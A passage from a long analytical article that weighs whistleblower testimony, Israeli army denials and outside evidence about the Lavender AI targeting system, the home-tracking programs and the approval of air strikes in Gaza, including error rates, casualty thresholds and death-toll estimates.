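In this example, lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 belong to the military wing. These people have lower scores than those already on the list, so a larger share of them are mistakes. The list grows by about a quarter, but the number of people outside the military wing more than doubles. Someone who checked the longer list against the broad definition would still report 90 per cent accuracy.

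Training the program on the broad definition adds 8,000 police and civil defence workers to the list. The reported error rate then falls from 5 to 4 per cent because the checkers would now count all of these workers as correct. Yet a quarter of the list has nothing to do with the military wing. An error rate therefore means little without the threshold and definition used, and the officers gave neither for the October 2023 test.

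The "15% error rate" that Screen Daily reports from *NAZA* also comes without a threshold or a definition. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean 5,550 errors. But the figure may have been a tolerated limit rather than a test result, and it is unclear whether it refers to Lavender or to the same period, so it is not good evidence that Lavender's error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

### Is a known error rate unlawful?

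In the interview and in *Automating civilian harm*, a research paper published in June 2026, Woodcock and Rehak argue that Israel's use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Their account of how the system works relies heavily on the same reporting by +972, so it doesn't independently confirm what the officers said. They add the interpretation that, because everyone in Gaza has a score, whoever sets the threshold decides, before anyone has looked at an individual case, how many people will become targets.

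The error rate alone does not make the system unlawful, since the law does not demand perfection and people also make mistakes when they select targets. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer defended accepting the margin of error for junior militants, saying there was no time in war to investigate each one. Neither gave an error rate for the older manual process, so their testimony does not show whether Lavender was more accurate than the analysts it replaced.

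An average error rate is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person is a lawful target, including under Additional Protocol I's rule that a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. (Israel has not joined the protocol, and lawyers dispute how far this rule binds it anyway.) If an officer knows only that a man is on a list with a 10 per cent error rate, the officer has reason to think the man is a militant but no information about whether he is one of the errors. One source said officers treated mistakes "statistically" and went ahead because the results were fine overall.

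The legal argument therefore depends largely on what happened after Lavender marked someone. Woodcock says that everyone above the threshold becomes a target for military strikes. If an analyst then examined each person's file properly, as the army maintains, the threshold determined only whom the analysts looked at, and they could still catch a mistake in the marking. If officers only confirmed that the target was male, as B. said, the threshold came close to determining whom the army would try to kill, and Woodcock and Rehak have a strong argument.

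### From a name to a house

The air force needed a location before it could bomb someone on Lavender's list. According to Abraham, the army's surveillance systems could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family home, and several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", then tracked people to learn when they were home. The programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his house. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing.

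One source called this "broad hunting" and said that officers copied and pasted names from the lists into the system, then waited to see whom they could kill. The sources said that officers entered several thousand people in the first two weeks, including Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later, they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. He said these included some minors, a claim that no other officer makes in the article.

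Another source said that one day he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he considered it a serious decision, and he said senior commanders did not make such decisions. In both his story and B.'s account of the threshold, each of which rests on one witness, officers responded to a shortage of strikes by making more people eligible for them.

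Tracking introduced mistakes that the test of Lavender's accuracy would not have caught. The staff had checked whether the people on the list were affiliated with Hamas, but apparently not whether each target still had his phone. B. said that a target would sometimes give his phone to his son, his older brother or a random man, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. He said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. By his description, though, the name on the list could be correct even when the army located the wrong person.

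A target could also leave after the alert. One source described a man who officers believed was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. The source said this case was one of his reasons for speaking. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the target was not there. One source said this had happened to him "many times", but none of them estimated how often it happened across the army.

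These possible mistakes accumulate. If Lavender was right about a person nine times in ten, the phone was still his just as often, and he was still at home just as often when the bomb fell, all three assumptions would hold in about 73 per cent of strikes, provided the mistakes were independent. Only the first rate has any basis in the testimony. The other two could be much higher or lower, so the real share is unknown, but the chance that a strike killed a Hamas member was probably lower than Lavender's 90 per cent.

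The accounts in *NAZA* broadly agree with those from 2024, though some of the witnesses are probably the same people. Abraham told Screen Daily that Israel had mapped every home in Gaza before 7 October, and that it designed some systems to wait until a target entered his house. The directors also said that the army sometimes bombed the wrong house. This suggests that the target was linked to the wrong address, which is a different failure from bombing a house after the target has left.

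Intelligence officers in the film also described an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones, according to Balmer's (2026) Reuters report, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*. They said that hearing "daddy's home" on a child's phone would be enough to trigger an airstrike. The 2024 article described tracking and automatic alerts but did not mention a child's phone. It is unclear from Balmer's report whether software or a person picked out the phrase, or whether this was part of Where's Daddy?

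Such a phrase could be better evidence that a man was in the house than the location of his phone, which he might have lent to someone. The listener would also learn from it that a child was probably there. If the officers' account is accurate, the army can't blame the child's death in such a strike on not knowing who was inside.

The six officers of 2024 disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said that it took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This is hard to reconcile with the other testimony that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war and began tracking everyone on them some weeks later. E. may have been describing his own unit, or one of the accounts may have the dates wrong. If he was right about the whole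 army, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the lists were becoming easier to use, and Lavender would have contributed to fewer deaths than the article suggests. By April 2024, according to Abraham's sources, the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed by then, so the tracking programs had few occupied addresses left to work with.

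## How the officers say strikes were approved, and what the army denies

The officers say that after Lavender had marked a man as a junior militant and a tracking program had found him at home, people made only two checks before the bombing. They confirmed that he was male and looked at how many civilians were likely to die with him. The army describes seven stages involving analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders. People approve the strikes in both accounts, so the disagreement is mostly about what they had to find out first.

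### The 20-second check

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He only had to hear whether the person's voice was a man's. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. He said they checked more carefully at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. He said he added nothing as a human beyond being a "stamp of approval".

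Other sources agreed that this was the only check required on a junior target's identity, and said they had to treat Lavender's choice more or less as an order. The 20-second figure seems to come from B. alone. It covers only part of the approval, because B. said permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

Listening for a man's voice would show if a target had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said happened often. It also would not show if Lavender had wrongly marked a male police officer as a fighter.

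Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work for one person. If B.'s practice was typical, the army put very little human effort into deciding whether the people on its longest list were militants.

Officers may not have spent 206 hours this way, because 37,000 names was a peak, they may never have checked many of them, and some early names received a fuller check. The calculation also leaves out the time other staff spent locating targets, estimating civilian deaths and planning strikes. A longer check isn't necessarily better if the file itself is wrong.

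One of the officers argued that there was no time to investigate junior targets. At half an hour per name, the whole list would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. The army may not have had a hundred analysts to spare that October, but the limit was partly a decision about where to put staff. B.'s pace also suggests this, since 50 checks of 20 seconds each take only about 17 minutes of a working day.

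The army's rules require much more than B. described. In its first detailed reply, printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army states that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" and verify that each target meets the legal definition. The IDF's June 2024 account adds that analysts must examine the sources behind any suggestion they receive from the Gospel.

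Neither document gives a minimum time or mentions the 20 seconds. In April 2024, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott pointed out in Opinio Juris that the army had not explicitly denied the figure. The seven points the army published in October 2026 don't mention it either.

The army came closer to a direct answer in January 2025, after the New York Times reported that officers in some units had treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF (2025) replied that this would breach its protocols and that it was "currently unaware" of such cases. But the officers who spoke to Abraham said the army had approved the practice.

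Neither side has published an order that would settle this. Commanders could have given the permission orally, or only to certain units, while the written procedure stayed the same. Both the officers' account of their instructions and the army's account of its rules would then be correct. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that the Guardian's sources described a change in practice. They said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off, but that pressure to find targets faster grew after 7 October.

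### What the army says the software does

The army's broadest denial about AI came in an April 2024 statement to The Guardian. It said the army uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a ...", and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

The army's statement contradicts the officers' account of how Lavender scored people. A database can store a score beside each name, so calling Lavender a database doesn't rule out scoring. The statement is also hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI. He said that a tool used in May 2021 had helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and explained, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The army could reply that this was a different tool, or one it had stopped using, but its published account of the Gospel and Lavender doesn't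 mention it.

Later statements put more emphasis on who makes the decision. On 11 September 2026, the day after *NAZA* premiered, the IDF said that only human personnel select and approve strikes. A military official went further on 24 September, telling i24NEWS that the army does not use AI to produce lists of targets (*IDF*, 2026). A week later the army returned to a narrower claim, that AI "has never independently selected targets" (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

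The officers' account is compatible with that last sentence, because they said that Lavender proposed names and officers approved them, so the software was not acting independently. Only the official's denial a week earlier contradicts their main allegation, because they described copying names from lists that software had produced.

The army also argues that the tools make strikes more accurate. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Better access to intelligence could well reduce mistakes, but to show that it had, the army would need to compare error rates with and without the tools and count the additional strikes that faster target production made possible.

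### How many civilian deaths an officer could accept

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army limited how many civilians officers could kill alongside a junior militant. One put the limit at 20 and the other at 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, although in practice officers hardly considered civilian deaths and did not really count the people in each house. According to B., the limit then fell to five and later rose again. A., who served in a target operation room, remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service.

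The differences don't necessarily make the accounts unreliable, since the officers may have served at different times or in different rooms. The target's rank also mattered. D. described a calculation of "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander". B. said officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on 2 December 2023. The army said the target was Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander. Another source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023.

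A witness in *NAZA* gives similar figures, 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The army answers him directly in the fourth of its seven points, saying that binding directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

In its January 2025 reply, the army acknowledged that its rules may require approval from a higher level of command when the estimate of civilian harm passes certain numerical thresholds. The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that the film's witness had confused such a threshold with permission to kill that many people.

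The two readings differ on strikes expected to kill fewer civilians than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 and planners expect a strike on a junior militant to kill 12 civilians. On the army's reading, a mid-ranking commander may decide the case but must still ask whether killing this man is worth 12 civilian lives, and should sometimes refuse. On the officers' reading, nobody asks that question because 12 is less than 20. If commanders almost never refused a strike below the threshold, the threshold would have been an allowance in practice, regardless of the directive's wording.

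Some of the testimony fits the army's explanation well. A. said that officers could accept 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission", which is close to how a threshold for higher approval would look to lower-ranking officers. He also said that the army told officers outright that they could kill a target along with many civilians, and that proportionality "did not exist" in practice. He may have misunderstood the legal purpose of the number but accurately reported how his colleagues used it.

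B.'s memory of the lower limit is harder to explain as confusion. He said that when the limit fell to five, his team could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. If five had been only the threshold for needing a more senior commander's approval, the team could have asked for it. Perhaps they could have asked but rarely bothered for a junior target, or the request took too long. In any of these cases, the limit determined which houses they bombed.

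The army is also right that other militaries use thresholds. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and required permission from the head of US Central Command. He said the usual figure for a low-level commander was zero. A. says an Israeli officer could accept more deaths than that for a junior militant without asking anyone. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 people per strike, but the army rejects the description of this authority as sweeping.

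Records of refused strikes could help settle the question. Ynetnews' *IDF* reports that the army rejected hundreds of targets to protect civilians and hostages, and quotes an official saying that every officer in the process can halt a strike. This is some evidence that the reviews had an effect. But the army has spoken of "tens of thousands" of targeting missions in the war, so hundreds of refusals would be a few per cent at most. It would be more useful to know how often commanders refused strikes whose estimates were already below the threshold.

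In its January 2025 reply, the army also denies the claims about commanders. It says it never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" if it expected to endanger more than 100 people. B.'s account of the December strike appears to contradict this. But the army says in the same reply that it did attack senior figures who were with lower-ranking militants in important military infrastructure, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. Its denial therefore does not cover a strike of that kind expected to kill more than 100 civilians, if the commander was not the only target.

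### The strike said to risk 500 lives

The film's most disputed claim is about a single strike. In a scene described in Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), an anonymous witness says the army had an on-screen map of each neighbourhood, where staff could select buildings and see how many people a strike might harm. He says the system had detailed information on the residents of particular homes, and that "there was approval for 500".

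The army called this "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza in which it expected 500 civilian deaths or anything near that number. This denial covers what happened as well as what the rules allowed, so a record of one such approval would disprove it. *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026) reports that Colonel A., a fighter pilot and former base commander, also disputed the claim. He could speak from experience about how the air force plans strikes, but one pilot is unlikely to know about every approval in the war.

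The army also argued that nobody had credibly alleged a strike that killed close to 500 people. This is good evidence that no strike killed that many, because rescuers, relatives and journalists in Gaza would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence that no such strike was approved, since commanders might have cancelled it, or far fewer people might have been in the buildings than the software predicted. The number of deaths approved can differ widely from the number confirmed. In Nofal's case, a source said the army had authorised about 300 deaths, while a paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day. That count isn't a final toll, because residents spent five days digging out the dead and injured.

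*'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (i24NEWS, 2026) summarises the army's formal reply, in which the army complains that the film gives no targets, dates or locations for the strikes it describes. The complaint is justified for the figure of 500, where outsiders have only one man's word against the army's. Abraham's 2024 report named Nofal and Farhat and dated both strikes, so outsiders could look for survivors and compare accounts. The army is better placed to resolve the dispute over the figure, since it could release the highest estimate that any commander approved. Until someone produces a record or a second witness to the same strike, the figure is much less secure than the claims about how officers checked names.

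### Did the witnesses see only the first stage?

The army's main argument against *NAZA* is that intelligence staff guessed at parts of the process they never saw. The official who spoke to i24NEWS set out seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and cross-check intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners outside intelligence choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
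4. Legal advisers review the plan.
5. An operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm and approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check new surveillance before the attack and may cancel it.
7. A separate unit reviews the result.

According to the official, all the interviewees worked in the first stage and had no access to the later ones. "Analysts don't sit at his table," he said of the commander. It is unclear how the army could know this. On 11 September it had said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army at all, and it was still trying to identify them. The army was more cautious in its formal reply of 1 October, where it wrote that the witnesses "usually refer to only limited, initial stages". The argument is still worth testing, because it affects some claims much more than others.

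| Claim | Stage | Effect of the army's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Officers checked only that junior targets were male | 1–2 | Little, since this was intelligence work |
| Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without reading the raw intelligence | 1–2 | Little, for the same reason |
| Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior target | 5 | Some, since they could know the number and misread its legal purpose |
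| Commanders approved a strike expected to kill about 500 | 3–5 | A lot, unless the witness saw the approval itself |
| The army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets | 7 | Some, since another unit might have checked |
| Commanders intended to kill families | None | A lot, unless the witness heard this from the commanders |

The argument is strongest on the number of expected deaths. An analyst might see a high early estimate, learn that the strike went ahead and assume that commanders had accepted the number. The official said that later steps can reduce the estimate by narrowing the target, changing the weapon or the timing, or using newer evacuation data. If planners first expected a large bomb to kill 40 people at night, then expected a smaller one aimed at a single floor to kill eight, the analyst would remember the first estimate.

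Three officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones. C. said this usually meant destroying the whole house with everyone in it. The army replied in 2024 that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft systems calculate the release point, and that most of its munitions were precision-guided. Calculating the release point helps an unguided bomb hit the right house, but it doesn't protect the family inside.

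The argument weakens the testimony about Lavender much less. The army decides whether a man is a militant in the first two stages, and the people who worked on those stages are the best witnesses to how it decided. If the identification is wrong, a later change of weapon might save his neighbours, but he would still be targeted by mistake.

Some witnesses also seem to have seen more than the official acknowledged. A. and B. both served in target operation rooms. One of Abraham's sources said he had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes, and Abraham and Szor write that some of the people in their film calculated expected deaths or approved bombings. The army insists that only operational commanders approve strikes.

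The officers and the army may be using "approve" differently. An intelligence officer could clear a target by confirming that the man was at home, and think of that as authorising the bombing, while a commander elsewhere held the formal power to decide. This would weaken a witness's claim to have made the final decision, but not his account of what he knew when he gave clearance.

Cox, a former US military lawyer who defends the army's methods, unintentionally gave another reason for doubt in his reply to Elliott's essay in Opinio Juris. He rejected the idea that intelligence and operations staff should work separately. He wrote that in practice they work closely together in "fusion cells", and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. He was describing targeting in general, not an Israeli operation room he had seen. But if Israeli staff worked similarly, intelligence officers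 would have heard a lot about the later stages.

Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports a related complaint that the film left out the planners, lawyers and commanders. Their testimony would be valuable, especially on how often they changed or stopped a strike. The army could let some of them answer detailed questions about the autumn of 2023, since its statements mostly describe the procedure they were supposed to follow.

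### Formal approval and actual judgement

Elliott argued that the two accounts can be reconciled because the army describes how the tools and the process are meant to work, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks of a war. The wording of the army's denials supports him. Three of its seven points, on distinguishing fighters from civilians, fixed casualty numbers and evacuation warnings, explicitly describe "binding IDF directives" and don't address what officers did with the lists of names.

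A strike could pass through all seven stages without anyone asking whether the target was a militant, even though people made every decision, as the army says. In such a case, Lavender marks a man, and an officer listens for a male voice. A second officer approves the name because the first one did. A planner chooses an unguided bomb. A lawyer sees the man listed as a confirmed militant, with an estimate of 12 civilian deaths, and a commander notes that 12 is within his authority. Surveillance staff see nothing new before the attack, and the reviewers record that the house was destroyed.

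This sequence is invented, and the second officer's role is the most doubtful part of it. The army says that this officer verifies the material, but Abraham's sources said that no check beyond the target's sex was required for junior targets. If a second officer had read the file properly, most of the criticism of the 20-second checks would lose its force. None of the officers quoted in 2024 described anyone reading the file for a junior target.

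Elliott tried to test the later stages with the army's figures. The army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each lawyer around 17 minutes per target. He thought diligent review was implausible at that pace. Cox answered that not every target needs a lawyer, particularly in a large war, and that commanders with good legal training can handle many cases themselves.

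Cox's objection is reasonable, and the army had probably examined some of those targets before the war. The figures predate the general approval of Lavender's lists, so they can't show how the army reviewed the names on them. But the figures do show that the army was approving strikes very quickly. The IDF conceded in January 2025 that in some phases officers lacked the time or resources to use certain methods of estimating civilian casualties, though it said this did not violate the law.

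Elliott's explanation works best for the daily routine of checking names. It doesn't resolve the factual disputes over whether Lavender predicted who was a militant and whether commanders approved a strike expected to kill about 500 civilians. The army's records could provide a fairly direct test of how officers checked names. The army's own sample suggested that about one in ten of Lavender's selections was wrong. Officers who examined each file properly should have rejected roughly that share, while officers who only listened for a male voice would have rejected very few. The army has not published the rejection rate for October and November 2023.

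## What outside evidence confirms and contradicts

Outsiders don't have the army's records, so they have to test the witnesses' accounts against other evidence. Some of that evidence comes from the army itself, including remarks by two senior officers who promoted this kind of software before the war.

### What two officers said before the war

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, whom the army named only as Colonel Yoav, gave a talk about a system for finding people who resemble known suspects. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. The Jerusalem Post adds that the unit identified the suspects' close contacts before ranking the results.

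The officers who spoke to Abraham described Lavender in much the same way. Yoav gave his talk more than a year before their testimony appeared, and he was advertising the technology rather than criticising it. His talk is therefore strong evidence that the army had software for ranking suspected militants, at least in 2021. But he didn't mention Lavender, and he said the new methods had helped produce 200 targets during the 2021 operation, far fewer than the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked.

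Yossi Sariel, who then led Unit 8200, wrote the 2021 book that proposed a target-generating machine. Davies and McKernan traced the book to a private Google account in his name and confirmed his authorship with several sources (*Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*). According to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald, Sariel also championed the Gospel. He announced his resignation in September 2024, acknowledging that his unit had failed to give a decisive warning of the Hamas attack (Israel Hayom, 2024).

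In the book, Sariel described people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. This makes it more plausible that the unit he commanded later shortened its checks. But the book is a proposal, so it can't show what orders he or anyone else gave in October 2023.

The army described the Gospel publicly on 2 November 2023, four weeks before Abraham's first report. According to Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”*, the army said the system made recommendations to a researcher, and the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. This could mean that two independent judgements ought to agree, or that the person is expected to agree with the machine.

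*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, questions whether the Gospel is as sophisticated or autonomous as press reports suggest. This is a reasonable warning against treating the system as a machine that runs the war, but it matters less to the officers' main complaint about how little people checked its output.

### The army's target counts

The army's own figures confirm that it bombed Gaza much faster than in earlier wars. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) reports that the army had struck more than 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, or about 430 a day. In May 2021, it struck around 1,500 in eleven days, or about 136 a day.

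The pace then fell. Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024) gives a total of 29,000 air targets in Gaza by about 20 February, which implies roughly 137 a day since early November. That is almost the same as the daily rate in 2021, though it continued for months. The peak therefore came in the weeks when, according to the officers, commanders were demanding more targets.

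It is much harder to work out how many of these targets came from software. Breaking Defense notes that the army doesn't define "target". About 7,000 of the 29,000 were "lightning strikes" that troops in the field urgently requested, so many of them probably did not come from a list prepared in advance.

The army's figures for new targets are also hard to reconcile. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from the first days of the ground invasion, reports that the military's Target Directorate began the war with several thousand targets in Gaza, had since tripled its list and was producing about 150 a day. At that rate it would have added around 4,000 in four weeks, too few to triple a list of several thousand. Five months later, the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) reported that the intelligence target centre had newly "marked as potential threats" only about 3,600 targets during the war,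 or about 20 a day.

The three figures may count different things, such as people, buildings or approved attack plans. If the lowest figure covers everything the software found, the Gospel and Lavender contributed far less than the officers suggest. If it leaves out junior militants at home, it doesn't measure Lavender's contribution. The army could resolve this by publishing its definitions.

### A larger group of witnesses

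Kingsley and his colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials for their December 2024 investigation, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents. Some of the interviewees may also have spoken to Abraham, but his six Lavender sources are too few to account for the results.

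The investigation supports much of what those six said about the pressure to find targets and the permission to risk civilian lives. Eleven officers and officials said the air force had used up much of its vetted list within days, and five officers said many colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. The 7 October order let officers risk 20 civilian lives per strike, which matches the higher of the two limits Abraham's sources remembered.

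Their memories of later limits match the Times's findings less closely. B. said the limit fell to five civilians after the first week and later rose. The Times found that the standard limit stayed at 20 until 5 November, when officers began to need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on junior militants who posed no imminent threat. B.'s unit may have received a stricter instruction for a time, since five was one of the army's existing risk levels, but the Times did not report one.

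The newspaper's sources gave a more mixed picture of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including one code-named Lavender. Their description is close to the army's own. Three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. In other units, officers had to overhear a man talking about his role in Hamas's military wing before treating him as one. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied from unit to unit.

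This is probably the best available evidence on the dispute over checking. It makes B.'s account hard to dismiss as one man's misunderstanding, but it also suggests that his experience was not typical of the whole army. It doesn't confirm the 20 seconds he said he spent on each name, or the 10 per cent error rate.

### Estimates of who was inside

Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used the phone-based map of 620 blocks to estimate civilian deaths. They usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. These estimates could be badly wrong when displaced relatives moved in together or the phone network failed.

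On 16 November 2023, the army hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City in a strike that it said targeted a tunnel. Sixteen relatives had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside when the bomb fell and that at least 42 of them died. Because the neighbourhood had largely emptied, the formula would have suggested that only a handful of people were in the house. The Times did not obtain the estimate that officers actually used.

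In the Malaka case, officers may have approved the strike without knowing that dozens of people were in the house. But some witnesses in *NAZA* describe hearing families through hacked phones before they approved a bombing. Three officers told the Times that colleagues sometimes hacked phones in this way, but seven officers and officials said there was often no time for it, particularly with junior targets. Both accounts can therefore be true, and they raise different questions about responsibility.

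The Times also found a case that resembles the officers' accounts of absent targets. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. An official familiar with the attack and a second person described it. One case can't show how often targets had left before a strike.

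### Approvals for more than 100 deaths

Four officers involved in selecting targets told the Times that commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. In September 2026, a senior officer told Ben Kimon that the permitted numbers reached only a few dozen. These accounts contradict each other unless the officer meant the rules in force in 2026.

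The investigation also suggests a possible source for the film's disputed figure of 500. On the night of 8 October 2023, the high command issued an order that allowed strikes across Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. It removed this daily limit two days later. The witness who recalled "approval for 500" may have remembered the limit as permission for a single attack. This is a guess, but it would reconcile his memory with the army's denial that it ever approved a strike expected to kill 500 people.

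### Families killed at home

Airwars, a London-based organisation that records civilian deaths, collects local reports, photographs and relatives' posts about each strike, then checks the location and the names. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023, in which at least 5,139 civilians died, including 1,900 children.

More than nine in ten of the women and children died in residential buildings. At least 4,557 of the 5,139 civilians died alongside a relative. Named victims lost an average of 14 family members in the same incident, compared with eight in the May 2021 war. These figures strongly support the claim that the army bombed many occupied homes, though the average rose partly because extended families gathered in whichever house seemed safest.

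Airwars found public evidence of a dead militant in only 26 of 606 incidents, about 4 per cent. At least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants died in those 26. The percentage doesn't measure how often strikes hit their targets, because relatives may not mention that a dead man belonged to Hamas, and a militant who died may not have been the target. Airwars also assumes that a person is a civilian unless it finds evidence otherwise, and leaves out strikes that harmed only militants. The low percentage is consistent with the officers' accounts of wrongly marked or absent men, but doesn't show how common either was.

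Even careful investigators miss some of the dead. After four munitions destroyed a six-storey building near Nuseirat on 31 October 2023, Human Rights Watch identified 106 of the dead and Airwars identified 112, according to Truthout. Their combined list has 136 names, so Human Rights Watch identified 82 of the 112 people on Airwars' list, or about 73 per cent. If the two groups found names independently, Human Rights Watch identified about the same share of all the dead, which implies a toll of around 145, within Airwars' range of 133 to 164. The true toll could be higher, because both groups would have struggled to identify a family with no surviving relatives.

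On the same day, the army bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Airwars counted between 126 and 143 civilian deaths. The army said it had also killed "scores" of militants, while Airwars, lacking an exact number, used a range of 12 to 24, as Common Dreams reported. Three officers told the Times that this was one of the strikes approved despite an expected risk to more than 100 civilians. The death toll makes their account more credible, but it can't establish what estimate of civilian deaths the commander who approved the strike saw beforehand.

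### How many of the dead were fighters

Gaza's health ministry counts the dead but does not separate fighters from civilians. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) tests the ministry's total against a survey of 2,000 households, conducted around the New Year of 2025. Interviewers asked who had lived in each household on the day before the war and what had happened to them. The researchers estimated from the answers that 75,200 people had died violently by 5 January 2025, with an uncertainty range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported about 49,090.

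Women, children and people over 64 accounted for 56 per cent of the estimated deaths. Even if every man aged 18 to 64 who died was a fighter, most of the dead were not, assuming few people in the other groups were fighters. Men of that age made up about 30 per cent of the people in the raw sample but 48 per cent of its violent deaths. They were therefore more likely than others to be killed, though this may be partly because they fought on the ground or went out to find food.

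The survey covers all violent deaths, not just those from air strikes. Its interviewers could not reach northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people displaced from those areas. They also could not include households in which everyone had died, which is a serious gap in evidence about the bombing of family homes.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, used figures the reporters obtained in May 2025 from a classified military intelligence database. The database listed 47,653 people whom the army considered active fighters, 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. The health ministry's toll was then 53,000, so these 8,900 people made up about 17 per cent of the dead, and the reporters counted the other 83 per cent as civilians.

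The 83 per cent figure assumes that all the dead not listed as fighters in the database were civilians. The reporters' own sources said that the database left out fighters whom the army couldn't identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the ministry's toll was probably also too low. If the toll in May 2025 missed the same share of deaths as the household survey found, the true toll was about 81,000, and around 13,600 of the dead could have been fighters without changing the 83 per cent.

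The outlets that reported on the database also published the Lavender testimony, so their report is not fully independent of it. The army confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without providing others. ACLED, which tracks conflicts worldwide, provides a partial check. By October 2024 the army claimed to have killed 17,000 fighters, but the army's own more detailed reports accounted for only about 8,500.

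The Israeli army's later estimate of the number of dead Hamas fighters is much higher, at about 25,000 in January 2026, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. With the Gaza health ministry's total of 71,667 dead, that would mean about 65 per cent were civilians. Israeli media reported that the army had accepted a total of around 70,000, according to Reuters (2026), but The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* quotes a military spokesman saying that these reports "do not reflect official data".

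Part of the gap may come from how soldiers reported deaths. An Israeli security source told +972 that early counts relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. One battalion recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, but an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. This resembles the American practice of recording unidentified men as enemies killed in action.

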